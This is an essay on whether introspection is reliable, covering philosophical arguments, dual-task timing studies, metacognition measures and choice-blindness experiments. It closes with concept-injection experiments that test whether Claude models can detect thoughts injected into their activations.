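Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel disagree on this point, and they debated Hurlburt's method in their book *Describing Inner Experience? Proponent Meets Skeptic* (2007), with Hurlburt as the proponent. The method, which Peels lists as "descriptive experience sampling", needs people's reports of single moments to be reliable. Schwitzgebel agrees that careful interviewing about random samples might protect people from error and deserves investigation, but he saw no robust scientific evidence that it does. One of his examples of someone who believed she had a wide area of clear vision is Melanie, who appears in the book. If he is right about vision, the method does not remove every gross error. It could still be accurate about something simpler, such as whether there were words in someone's head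 when the beeper went off, though nobody can check such a report by looking at the person's eyes.

### Which judgements are safe?

Schwitzgebel thinks that some philosophers confuse two uses of "appears" when they say that a claim about how things appear can't be false because it makes no claim about how they are. "It appears that the Democrats are headed for defeat" is a hedged opinion about an election, and usually doesn't describe the speaker's experience. "The top line appears longer", said of a drawing that the speaker knows to be an illusion, describes how the drawing looks to her, and she can be wrong about that. For example, if she has read that a cross looks taller than it is wide, she may report a slight illusion that isn't part of her experience.

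He accepts that a few thoughts can't be false. Anyone who thinks "I am thinking" is right, because having the thought makes it true. But the sentence "This sentence has five words" also makes itself true, as does the message "I'm holding two flags" when a man signals it with semaphore flags. Each would be true even if a stroke or indigestion had caused it, so the truth of "I am thinking" doesn't show that anyone is good at observing their own mind.

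Schwitzgebel also grants that it is very hard to be wrong about a vivid pain, or about seeing red when looking straight at a bright red object in good light. Even these judgements aren't immune to the doubts Descartes raised about the world. People make ridiculous judgements in dreams, and Schwitzgebel reports having taken a seal for his sister in one without noticing anything wrong. If I might be dreaming, my judgement that I am having an experience of red might be equally ridiculous, and there might be no such experience. He sees no reason to deny this possibility except a prior commitment to infallibility. This is slightly hasty, because someone who thinks the experience is part of the judgement has another reason.

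Smithies, in *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, agrees that such errors are possible, and for the sake of argument grants that introspection is unreliable, but he thinks that much of the Cartesian view survives. He distinguishes two kinds of error:

- A *brute error* is a false belief that fits the evidence. Someone who dreams of a fire, and believes that there is one, has the evidence of her senses on her side.
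- A *basing error* is a false belief that does not fit the evidence. Descartes's example is a madman who thinks that he is made of glass.

According to Smithies, all introspective errors are basing errors, because having an experience is what justifies you in believing that you have it. A person who mistakes ice for a red-hot poker has every justification for believing that he feels cold, but does not base his belief on it. Perception is different because our senses can give us good evidence for something false.

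It follows that whenever people disagree about their experience, those who are right have better justification, even if neither side can tell. This sounds odd in the dispute about feet in shoes, where both sides seem to have done equally well. Smithies answers that people may have a justification they can't use, and that by ordinary standards it may be most reasonable to suspend judgement. He also has to reject the theory that justification depends on how reliably one forms true beliefs. His distinction may well preserve something of Descartes's contrast between mind and world, but it doesn't help a psychologist reading questionnaires, who can see what people believe about their experience but not which of those beliefs are properly based on it.

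She would do better to ask what kind of judgement each person is making. Ramm, following Tim Bayne and Maja Spener, says it would be perverse to doubt that one is hungry or has a severe toothache, or that orange looks more like yellow than like blue. Schwitzgebel says that judging introspection only by such cases "rigs the game". But choosing only emotion, peripheral vision and imageless thought would bias the assessment the other way. Nobody has a complete list of introspective judgements from which to draw a fair sample, so the claim that introspection is generally unreliable is hard to test as it stands.

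Schwitzgebel considers the objection that questions about the width of clear vision may push introspection too hard, and that failing them no more makes it unreliable than overheating at 120 miles an hour makes a car unreliable. He replies that people answer these questions as confidently as they answer questions about colour, and apparently in the same way. He is right that the two are not different activities, but it still seems possible to draw a rough line between noticing that a strong experience is present and describing how one's experience is organised. Nearly all his persuasive examples are of the second kind.

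Ramm doesn't deny that people make more mistakes about their experience than about the objects around them, but he traces these mistakes to attention, short-term memory and the concepts people use, not to a special fault in introspection. The same factors cause mistakes about the world. People miss a gorilla walking through a basketball game when they are attending to something else, and they miss the blur at the edge of their vision for a similar reason. If he is right, people should be able to improve. Someone who stares at her thumbnail at arm's length while attending to what lies around it soon notices how blurry the surroundings look.

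But people improve at judging the world partly because they find out when they are wrong. If I misjudge a step, I stumble. Schwitzgebel suspects that we are so confident about our experience because nobody ever scolds us for getting it wrong and we never see decisive evidence that we have. The woman at her desk could have gone on believing for the rest of her life that her clear vision covered a square foot.

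## Judging one's own speed and certainty: introspection measured against performance

Nothing corrects the woman at her desk, but psychologists can check people's reports about things an experimenter can measure, such as how quickly someone responded or whether their answer was right. Unlike a brain measure of pain, a clock and an answer key don't need calibrating against people's reports.

### A delay that people don't report

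In 2008, Corallo, Sackur, Dehaene and Sigman compared people's estimates of their own response times with the actual times. Participants did two quick tasks in close succession. After every trial, they marked a point on a line to estimate how long each response had taken. When the second stimulus comes very soon after the first, people respond to it much more slowly. The participants' estimates did not reflect this delay at all.

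Bratzke and Janczyk (2020), in *Introspection about backward crosstalk in dual-task performance*, note that people's estimates of their own response times in Corallo and colleagues' number task reflected both how the numbers were written and how far apart they were. People in that task therefore weren't simply bad at timing themselves.

The usual explanation of the delay is a bottleneck. Each task has a perceptual stage (seeing or hearing the stimulus), a central stage (choosing the response) and a motor stage (pressing the button). The brain can overlap most stages of the two tasks, but it can handle only one central stage at a time, so the second task's central stage has to wait until the first's is finished.

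Bryce and Bratzke (2014), in *Introspective reports of reaction times in dual-tasks reflect experienced difficulty*, simulated this with made-up but realistic durations. Suppose the first task is to judge whether a tone is high or low, and the second is to judge whether a symbol is a plus or a minus. It takes 50 milliseconds (ms) to hear the tone and 150 ms to see the symbol. Each decision takes 500 ms and each button press 100 ms.

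- **Symbol 1,250 ms after the tone:** the first task is over, so the second response takes 150 + 500 + 100 = 750 ms.
- **Symbol 50 ms after the tone:** the person has seen the symbol 200 ms after the tone, but she is still deciding about the tone until 550 ms. The second task waits for 350 ms, and the response takes 1,100 ms.

They also ran the experiment, with 16 people. The second response was 366 ms slower at the shortest gap than at the longest, but people's estimates of their response time did not change reliably with the gap. In the same trials, people did notice a delay less than a seventh as large. They were 49 ms slower when the symbol was hard to make out, and they estimated the difference at 66 ms.

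### When does the inner clock start?

In *Mapping introspection's blind spot* (2010), Marti, Sackur, Sigman and Dehaene studied how participants experienced trials with two stimuli. After each trial, participants estimated their two response times, the gap between the stimuli, and the free time between deciding about the first stimulus and the arrival of the second. The researchers concluded that people were largely unaware of the delay before they began deciding about the second stimulus. They proposed that a person becomes conscious of the second stimulus only once she has decided about the first, and starts timing from then.

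Two of the estimates seemed to support this. When the stimuli appeared together, people judged that they were about 250 ms apart. When the second stimulus arrived before they had finished deciding about the first, they still put the free time close to zero. But Bryce and Bratzke point out that Corallo and colleagues had found a similar overestimate of the gap when people watched and listened without responding. People tend to overestimate short intervals, so the 250 ms estimate may have nothing to do with delayed awareness.

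The explanation also makes a prediction that turned out to be wrong. If the person in the example starts timing when she finishes deciding about the tone, she has already taken in the symbol, so she times only the second decision and the button press:

| Gap between tone and symbol | Actual second response time | Estimate if awareness is delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1,100 ms | 600 ms |
| 1,250 ms | 750 ms | 750 ms |

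Her estimates should therefore be longer when the gap is long, even though her actual response times are shorter. Corallo and colleagues, Marti and colleagues, and Bryce and Bratzke did not find this pattern in people's estimates.

Bryce and Bratzke proposed instead that people estimate their response times in milliseconds from how hard each task felt, rather than by timing themselves. On this account, having to wait doesn't change the estimate because it doesn't make it harder to tell a plus from a minus, whereas a symbol that is hard to see feels harder and gets a longer estimate.

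To test this, they had people rate the difficulty of each task and estimate its duration. In a second experiment, with the symbol first and the tone second, the delay was 602 ms. This time people did report being slower at short gaps, though by much less than they were. They also made about twice as many errors on the tone at the shortest gap (6.6%) as at the longest (3.3%), and rated it more difficult. The time estimates followed the difficulty ratings, as Bryce and Bratzke's account predicts.

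Felt difficulty can't fully explain people's estimates, though. In both experiments, their actual response times helped to predict the estimates even after the researchers controlled for rated difficulty, so people seem to have had some sense of the time as well. Asking for two ratings after every trial may also have encouraged people to make them match. Bryce and Bratzke tried to prevent this by making one scale horizontal and the other vertical.

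### Hearing first or seeing first

Seven years later, the same two researchers found a result that neither explanation predicts. By then they had stopped asking for separate estimates, because people gave poor ones even when they only watched a replay of someone else's trial. Instead, participants placed four markers on a timeline, one for each stimulus and one for each response. People who watched replays could reproduce the delay this way, but people who had just done the tasks themselves could not.

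Bryce and Bratzke (2021), in *The surprising role of stimulus modality in the dual-task introspective blind spot*, report six experiments with the timeline. People were unaware of the delay in the three experiments where a sound came before a symbol, but aware of it in the three where the visual stimulus came first. The 2014 experiments fit this pattern, since people partly reported the delay only when the symbol came before the tone.

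If attention to one task kept the next stimulus out of consciousness, it shouldn't matter which one people heard and which they saw. Bryce and Bratzke suggest that the difference comes from memory, and that how well people can reconstruct a trial depends on which memory systems stored and rehearsed its events. These results are tentative, because each experiment had only 16 people and "unaware" means that the researchers found no effect. But several earlier studies that presented the sound first also found none.

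Results from other tasks are mixed. What someone has to do in the second task can speed up or slow down her first response, and Bratzke and Janczyk found that people's estimates reproduced this subtle effect but missed the much more obvious delay. They call introspection here "intriguingly accurate and severely limited at the same time". *Timing of internal processes* adds that when people switch between tasks that don't overlap, they do report the extra time switching takes. Bratzke and Bryce (2022), in *Subjective estimates of total processing time in dual-tasking*, found that people's estimates of how long a whole trial took reflected both the gap and the difficulty of the second task. However, someone can be right about the total without noticing that she spent part of it waiting.

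### Saying "sure"

Experimenters can also test how well people can tell whether they have just got something right. Suppose Ann and Ben each look at 100 pairs of patterns and say which pattern in each pair has more dots. After each answer, they say "sure" or "unsure". Both get 70 right and 30 wrong.

A *hit rate* is how often people report that something is the case when it is, and a *false-alarm rate* is how often they report it when it isn't. Here the hit rate is the share of correct answers that came with a "sure", and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that did.

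| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" when correct (hit rate) | 49 of 70 (0.70) | 63 of 70 (0.90) |
| "Sure" when wrong (false-alarm rate) | 12 of 30 (0.40) | 21 of 30 (0.70) |
| "Sure" and correct, or "unsure" and wrong | 67 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
| Correct answers among those marked "sure" | 80% | 75% |

Ben looks like the better judge of when he is right in the third row, and Ann does in the fourth. Both scores are misleading because they mix *sensitivity*, which is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with *bias*, which is how willing the person is to say "sure" at all. Ben says "sure" 84 times and Ann 61 times.

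Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, or how well a person's confidence distinguishes their correct answers from their wrong ones, from their willingness to say "sure". In this model, each answer comes with a feeling of being right, which varies from trial to trial but is stronger on average when the answer is correct. Plotted by strength, the feelings after correct answers form one bell curve, and those after wrong answers form another further to the left. A person says "sure" whenever the feeling exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold makes them say "sure" more often after both correct answers (hits) and wrong ones (false alarms), but doesn't move the curves. Sensitivity is the distance between the curves' peaks, measured in standard deviations.

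Ann's hit rate of 0.70 puts her threshold 0.52 below the peak for correct answers, and her false-alarm rate of 0.40 puts it 0.25 above the peak for wrong ones, so the peaks are about 0.78 apart (the rounded figures add up to 0.77). Ben's threshold is 1.28 below the peak for correct answers and 0.52 below the peak for wrong ones, so his peaks are 0.76 apart. On this measure they are almost equally good at telling when they are right, but Ben says "sure" more readily.

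### What meta-d′ corrects

This calculation is still too simple, partly because sensitivity also depends on how hard the task is. Suppose someone bases her confidence perfectly on the evidence she has. When she gets 70% of answers right, she might have a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.47. If the dots become easier to judge, so that she is right 84% of the time, the same threshold gives her rates of 0.80 and 0.38. She then looks much better at judging herself, even though only the task has changed.

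The other problem is that feelings of being right don't really form two neat bell curves. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) leaves out Kunimoto's *a′*, a well-known measure built on a similar idea, because that measure relies on wrong assumptions about these curves.

Maniscalco and Lau (2012) found a way round both problems. They start from *d′*, the standard measure of how well someone does the task itself, and then calculate how good at the task an ideal rater would have to be to produce the person's actual confidence ratings. This second figure, *meta-d′*, is in the same units as *d′*, so dividing it by *d′* gives a ratio, called the M-Ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the person's confidence is as informative as her performance would lead us to expect. A ratio below 1 means that some of the information available for the task is missing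 from her confidence ratings.

If Ann and Ben have no preference for either answer, getting 70% right gives each of them a *d′* of about 1.05. Fitting the ideal rater to their ratings gives Ann a meta-*d′* of about 1.3 and Ben about 1.6. Both are above *d′*, which can happen if people sometimes realise just after answering that they have pressed the wrong button.

Ben now seems to be ahead, but his lead depends on very few answers. If he had said "sure" on just two more of his mistakes, his meta-*d′* would have been about 1.2, below Ann's. We can be confident that he says "sure" more often than she does, but 100 trials are far too few to tell which of them judges their own answers better.

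Rahnev tested 17 measures of this kind on six large datasets. To check that they measured what they were supposed to, he altered some of the confidence ratings by one point, lowering them for correct answers and raising them for wrong ones. All 17 scores fell, as they should. Among 70 people who had each done 3,000 trials, the average meta-*d′* fell from 1.14 to 0.98 when he altered the ratings on 2% of trials, and to 0.72 when he altered 6%.

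None of the measures was perfect. Many still depended strongly on how well people did the task, though only weakly on how readily they gave high ratings. Scores from two halves of a person's trials were very similar, but for most measures, scores from different occasions agreed poorly. One session is therefore weak evidence that Ann is a good judge of herself, since she might do quite differently next time.

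### How well people usually do

An average meta-*d′* of 1.14 is well above zero, the score for ratings that have nothing to do with being right. So people's confidence usually does tell us something about their accuracy, but how much it tells us varies a great deal between tasks. Dehaene, in *Introspection et métacognition*, a summary of his 2011 lectures at the Collège de France, gives several examples:

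- When a word is on the tip of someone's tongue, she really is more likely to recognise it later than a word that isn't.
- In an experiment by Metcalfe (1986), people working on puzzles rated every ten seconds how close they felt to the solution. They felt *closer* before giving a wrong answer than before giving a right one.
- Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested people on logic, grammar and judging jokes, and the people who did worst overestimated their results the most.

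Dehaene thinks that people can introspect accurately only on what is, or has just been, in working memory, the small store of information we keep in mind from moment to moment. Someone who adds 23 and 18 can usually say what steps she took, but nobody can say how she gets from 2 + 1 to 3. He thinks we base most other judgements about our own minds on clues, such as how familiar a question seems. This would explain why people judge themselves well in some tasks and badly in others, because the same clue can be reliable in one and misleading in another. The puzzle solvers may well have had a clue that usually works.

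So asking how reliable introspection is, without saying about what, is too broad a question, a bit like asking how accurate people's memories are. The best answer is a pair of rates for a particular kind of report and task. A person who almost always knows when she has misjudged the number of dots may still be poor at saying how long she took.

### Does this tell us anything about experience?

A Cartesian could accept nearly all of these results. The time between a symbol and a button press isn't a mental state, and neither is the accuracy of a judgment about dots. If Marti and colleagues are correct, someone who misses the delay has accurately reported the time since she became conscious of the symbol, and her mistake is about when it appeared. If Bryce and Bratzke's difficulty account is correct, she may know exactly how hard the task felt and err only in converting that feeling into milliseconds.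 On their later memory account, she might have noticed the wait when it happened but forgotten it before she filled in the timeline. None of these explanations requires a false belief about a present experience.

This is stronger evidence against self-intimation, because something was going on in her mind that she didn't notice. Dehaene (2026) says in lecture slides that the second stimulus is visible but the brain doesn't process it immediately. But if the waiting wasn't conscious, it doesn't refute the version of self-intimation that covers only conscious states. The same may be true of the absent-minded driver.

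Accurate confidence ratings don't show that people have good access to their experience either. Dehaene describes a study by Kanai and colleagues (2010) in which people's confidence matched their accuracy better than chance, even on trials where they said they had not seen the stimulus. In work by Lucie Charles in his own laboratory, people could tell better than chance whether they had made a mistake about a number they said they couldn't see, though they detected errors far better when they could see it. So a person may have some idea of whether she is right without being aware of what she is right about. The psychologists still had to rely on participants' reports that they had seen nothing, which can't be checked against a correct answer.

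Typists can monitor their own errors without knowing it. Logan and Crump (2010) had a computer secretly correct some of typists' errors and insert others they had not made. The typists took credit for the corrections and blame for the inserted errors. But they slowed down after their own errors, including ones they had not consciously noticed.

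## Reasons given for choices never made: confabulated explanations

Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden found that people will explain a choice they never made, much as the typists took credit for a computer's corrections. An experimenter can record which of two things someone picks, and so doesn't have to rely on the person's own report.

### A card trick with two faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs, and three of them involved a trick:

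1. The experimenter held up two photographs, with a copy of the opposite face hidden behind each.
2. The participant pointed at the face she preferred.
3. The experimenter laid the photographs down and slid the hidden card across to her, covering the one she had chosen with his sleeve.
4. She picked up the card, and he immediately asked why she had chosen it.

She was now looking at the face she had rejected a couple of seconds earlier. The experimenter also asked for her reasons on three ordinary trials, so the researchers could compare the two sets of answers.

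Excluding two people who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter fumbled it, participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Afterwards the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed something pick out the suspicious photographs. Including these later detections, participants caught no more than 26% of the swaps. Swaps were no easier to catch when the two photographs looked very different than when they looked alike. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a swap. People are similarly overconfident about noticing changes to a scene.

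Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were too polite to say so. The scoring was generous, since it counted people who picked out the right photograph along with several wrong ones. The researchers had no doubt that most people would have caught the swaps at once if they had been asked to look for them.

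The reasons people gave are more interesting than the failure to notice. To illustrate the clearest kind, Johansson and colleagues imagine someone who picks a blonde woman, is handed the photograph of a dark-haired one, and explains the choice by the woman's dark hair. Dark hair can't have been the reason for choosing the blonde. The explanation is a *confabulation*, a sincere and fluent account of one's own mind that is not based on the state or process it describes. Other answers must have come from the original choice, such as "because she smiled", said of a woman with a solemn face. Many, such as "a nice face", fitted either photograph.

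Raters who did not know which answers followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between those answers and the others. People who had been tricked didn't give shorter answers or laugh more nervously either. The similarity doesn't support the radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, on which confabulation is the norm and we need special grounds for thinking that any such explanation is true. If forged banknotes look just like real ones, it doesn't follow that most banknotes are forged, only that nobody can pick out the forgeries by looking. Similarly, an explanation of a choice may be true, but its confidence and detail are poor evidence that it is.

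### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nearly thirty years earlier, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. Their paper became one of the most cited in the field, but Hall, Johansson and colleagues argued in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that no experimental programme had continued its work. They offered choice blindness as a remedy.

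In the best-known study in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) set up what looked like a consumer survey in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers tend to hold off choosing until they have seen everything. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, usually "with a worried glance at the interviewer".

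In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to bring a particular answer to mind later. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, should make people more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The cues raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall almost every pair, but they hardly ever mentioned the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

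Studies like these can show that people in general are wrong about what influenced them without showing that any particular person is. Some of the shoppers would have picked the right-hand pair wherever it lay, and they were correct to say that its position made no difference. The card trick avoids this problem, because a woman who picked the blonde is wrong if she says she chose the face for its dark hair.

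### What an observer would have said

Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain themselves by using shared theories about what makes people do things. Suppose someone says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect he has asked himself why people enjoy parties, come up with a sensible answer, and quickly checked that no one he strongly disliked was there. An observer could have explained his enjoyment nearly as well. The partygoer knows more about who was there, but he has not looked into his own mind and seen that the guests caused his enjoyment.

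If this is right, people who only hear about a situation should give the same explanations as people who were in it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job. They varied five facts about her, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent academic results or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had not read the file guessed what effect such facts would have.

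The researchers compared the answers using correlations, where 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| Rating of the applicant | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

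The participants were very accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, at 0.98. Everybody knows that good academic results make a person seem intelligent. On the other three ratings the participants had almost no idea what had influenced them, and their mistakes resembled the observers' mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows awareness of an influence only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

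That is a good test, and it could be applied to many other kinds of self-report. This use of it was fairly crude, though, because the correlations compare group averages for only five facts. If a few women knew that the spilled coffee had put them off, the averages might not show it. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that some subjects may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly, and that their studies don't show that people could never report such processes accurately.

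### Causes, past choices and present states

The woman who says she chose the dark-haired face for its hair is wrong about which face she chose and why. Both mistakes are about the past, if only by a few seconds, whereas the claim of infallibility covers only present mental states. Jackson could accept the whole experiment without giving up anything he says about pains and after-images. Her failure to notice the swap isn't an omission in the sense used here either, because she missed a change of photograph rather than a mental state of her own.

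Nisbett and Wilson say that a person knows his current sensations and what he is attending to, and that he knows his emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. They deny only that he can observe the process that led to these states, so they are not attacking the Cartesian claim about present mental states.

A shopper might have been right about everything that went through her mind. If the right-hand stockings seemed to her to have the finest knit, that may well be why she picked them, and she would be wrong only about what made them seem finer. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection in a similar way. It argues that sceptics have confused the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and have confused introspection with reasoning and with looking back. The first distinction fits the shopper well. But it protects introspection by excluding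 those causes from what introspection is supposed to reveal, and anyone who asks a customer why she chose something usually wants to know the cause.

One belief in the card trick does concern the present. The woman holding the wrong photograph apparently believes that she prefers this face, although she turned it down a moment ago. That belief could be false, but she may also have come to prefer the face by the time she explains herself. Johansson and colleagues mention that in longer series of trials, swapped photographs changed which faces people later preferred. In another study by Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom, people often remembered the swapped picture as their own choice.

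### Interpreting oneself

We can be wrong about our current attitudes if Peter Carruthers is right that we never introspect our beliefs, decisions or intentions. The National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011) explains that, on his *interpretive sensory-access* theory, we interpret ourselves much as we interpret other people, though we have some extra evidence about ourselves, such as our inner speech and mental images.

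Suppose a man silently says to himself, "I'll ring my mother tonight." On Carruthers's theory, he is aware of the words but still has to interpret them as a decision rather than an idle thought or a line he is rehearsing. He does this too quickly to notice, just as he does when he interprets what other people say aloud. Nisbett and Wilson had allowed that people have special knowledge of their own plans and evaluations, but Carruthers argues that people know even these by interpretation.

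Carruthers's argument relies partly on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. If an experimenter shows an instruction to the hemisphere that does not control speech, the patient might get up and walk because of it, then explain that he wanted a drink. According to Peters, one such patient, Joe, sincerely reported an intention that he had unknowingly made up, and Carruthers holds that the rest of us may be in the same position. Joe has the impression of introspecting his intention, so our having the same impression is no evidence that we are introspecting ours. Carruthers concludes that this impression should carry no weight when we compare theories of self-knowledge.

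Carruthers may be right about the impression, but it doesn't follow that people always interpret themselves. Someone who could introspect her decisions, but guessed when there was no decision to find, would behave in the same way. Joe's speaking hemisphere had no access to the instruction that made him act, and the woman with the wrong photograph had never chosen the face in front of her. Neither had anything of the right kind to introspect, so it is hardly surprising that they guessed. The examples show that people can't always tell when they are guessing, which is compatible with their introspecting successfully most of the time. Carruthers could reply that two methods are more complicated than one and that his opponents should give some evidence for the second. That is a reasonable demand, but it only shifts the burden of proof.

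Another objection compares self-knowledge with eyesight. Some philosophers hold that we see tables directly even though the brain does a great deal of unconscious work first, so perhaps we can also know our thoughts directly even if the brain has to interpret them. The essay on Carruthers's theory answers that, on the usual philosophical view, I know my own thoughts in a very different way from yours, and that this contrast disappears if the brain uses much the same process for both. This is a good answer to Shoemaker, whose constitutive view depends on the contrast. It has less force against Armstrong, who thought that telepathy could in principle do for other minds what introspection does for one's own.

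Some newer evidence suggests that people do interpret their own actions to work out what they have just chosen. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual trick. People received the face they wanted but had apparently reached it by the wrong action, and they rejected it with very high confidence. They seem to have treated what they had done as evidence of what they had chosen, even though this meant turning down the face they preferred.

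Refuting Carruthers would require finding someone who knew what she was thinking without relying on any words, images, behaviour or circumstances. Hurlburt's random sampling might find such cases, though only through reports that nobody else could check. If Carruthers is right, the Cartesian must give up the claim to infallibility about beliefs and decisions, but not about pains. His theory treats sensory states as the evidence we use to interpret our other mental states, and gives no reason to think we are wrong about the sensory states themselves.

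### Recalling the choice first

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, suspected that people usually report less than they know about their choices, partly because asking them *why* invites them to justify themselves instead of describing what they did. They repeated the card trick with 30 management and engineering students, using photographs from the Lund experiments. For two of the three swaps, the experimenter handed over the wrong photograph and asked for reasons in the usual way. For the other swap, the student received the photograph face down and turned it over only after an interview of 17 to 45 minutes.

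The interviewer began by asking the student to go back to the moment when she first saw the two faces, and to hear the question and see the pictures again. The interviewer then asked questions that supplied no content, such as what she looked at first, what happened next, and how she knew that she had decided. Whenever she drifted into explanations or generalities, the interviewer brought her back to that choice. The students said things like "I look at her globally, then I zoom on the mouth."

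Students detected 20 of the 25 swaps that followed a guided interview (80%), but only 16 of the other 48 (33%). The 33% rate is close to what the Lund group had found when people had unlimited time to choose. Students caught 8 of the 25 (32%) and 5 of the 48 (10%) as soon as they saw the photograph.

The interviewers knew which photographs they had swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues checked that the interviewers had revealed nothing about the faces, and argued that having a second person handle the cards would have changed the trick. A more serious difficulty is that the guided students recalled their choice *before* seeing the wrong face, while the others had the wrong face in front of them as they answered. Some of the improvement may have come from this difference in order. A third group that left the card face down for half an hour and talked about something else would help separate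 the effect of the order from the effect of the guidance.

Whichever it was, the students' memory of the face had survived for up to 45 minutes. People who miss the swap after two seconds therefore can't all have failed to take in the face they chose. But to catch a swap, a student only has to remember *which* face she picked. She might remember the face perfectly, and the order in which she looked at its features, and still be wrong that she chose it for the mouth. Petitmengin and colleagues believe that their interviews also give access to the process of deciding. They may be right, but the detection rates can't confirm what the students said about that process.

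### Checking the reasons themselves

One way to check whether people's reasons are correct is to measure what influenced them separately, by having them make many choices between options that differ in several respects. Suppose a woman chooses between pairs of flats with different rents and journey times. If she pays £100 more a month whenever it saves her twenty minutes a day, but not when it saves her ten, her choices show roughly how she trades money against time. Researchers can use these choices to calculate her *decision weights*, which are how much each feature counts towards her choice, and compare them with the weights she reports.

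Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) did this in five studies, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their method also allows for people who choose in different ways, such as someone who looks only at the rent. They found that people varied substantially but were often highly accurate about how they had chosen, and more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

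*Parental rights or parental wrongs* reported less encouraging results on how parents choose schools, using 2,674 choices among three schools that differed in seven respects. The weights parents stated and the weights inferred from their choices would have led to different schools 18% of the time. This fairly low rate is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because people with quite different priorities will often agree on a school that is better in most respects. Parents' ratings of each feature's importance matched the inferred weights only modestly, with an average correlation of 0.40. Even two respectable methods of measuring the same weights usually correlate at only 0.40 to 0.70, so poor self-knowledge may not account for the whole gap.

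In a student thesis, Farber (2026) reports that only 12.9% of 471 people choosing foods correctly named the feature that mattered most in their choices. With nine features, random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. But each person made only 27 choices, which is not many for estimating how much each of the nine features mattered, so some of the errors may be in those estimates rather than in what people said.

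Nisbett and Wilson had already suggested when people should be able to report accurately what influenced their choices. The real influence has to be noticeable and seem like a plausible reason, and there should be few other plausible reasons that had no influence. Rent and journey time meet the first two conditions because people choosing a flat expect to care about them, whereas the position of a pair of stockings does not. It also helps to ask people soon after they choose, before they forget what they saw.

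They would probably not have accepted accurate weights as proof of introspection. They knew that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could describe their own weights to some extent, and attributed this to training in which factors ought to count. That explanation is less convincing for the woman looking for a flat. She can't learn from general knowledge about tenants whether she cares more about her journey than her flatmate does. She may have learned it by introspection or by remembering the flats she has turned down, which her flatmate could remember too. A letting agent can use her answer in either case, but she is unlikely to mention a tendency to prefer whichever flat she sees last, if she has one.

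## Language models asked about their own internal states

A language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to continue a piece of writing one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can also answer questions about itself, often fluently, but this fluency is poor evidence of introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that models learn from text in which people describe their own minds, so a model can imitate introspection whether or not anything inside it matches the description.

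Models are still an unusually informative case, because researchers can set an internal state and then ask the model about it. Locke's initiators knew that the ice was cold but not how it felt to the blindfolded man, and psychologists had to calibrate their brain measure of pain against people's reports. With a model, researchers can read every number the network computes, change some of them while leaving the text unchanged, and ask whether anything is different, already knowing the right answer. Researchers have now run such experiments, which are close to what Bogardus's imaginary surgeon does.

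The researchers know only that they have added a certain pattern of numbers. This doesn't settle whether the pattern is a mental state, or whether the model's answer expresses a belief. But we can still distinguish two kinds of error. A model that answers "no" while the pattern is present fails to report it, and one that answers "yes" when the researchers have added nothing has something like a false belief.

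### Injecting a thought about dust

Lindsey works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and he calls his method *concept injection*. A model processes each token in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the token by a long list of numbers, called *activations*. To inject the concept of dust, Lindsey did the following:

1. He gave the model the request "Tell me about dust" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before it began to reply.
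2. He subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. The result was a list of numbers, or *vector*, that stands roughly for dust.
3. In a new conversation, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
4. As the model processed the question and wrote its answer, he added the dust vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to its activations at the same layer.
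5. For comparison, he also ran control trials in which he added nothing.

In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that dust felt "artificially prominent in my processing". Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, said there was an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the word. Without the last requirement, a model could read "dust" in its own answer and infer from it that a thought about dust had been injected.

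He tested nine Claude models that Anthropic had released, using 50 randomly chosen words. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the strength and layer that worked best, with that layer about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials, none of the released models claimed to detect a thought.

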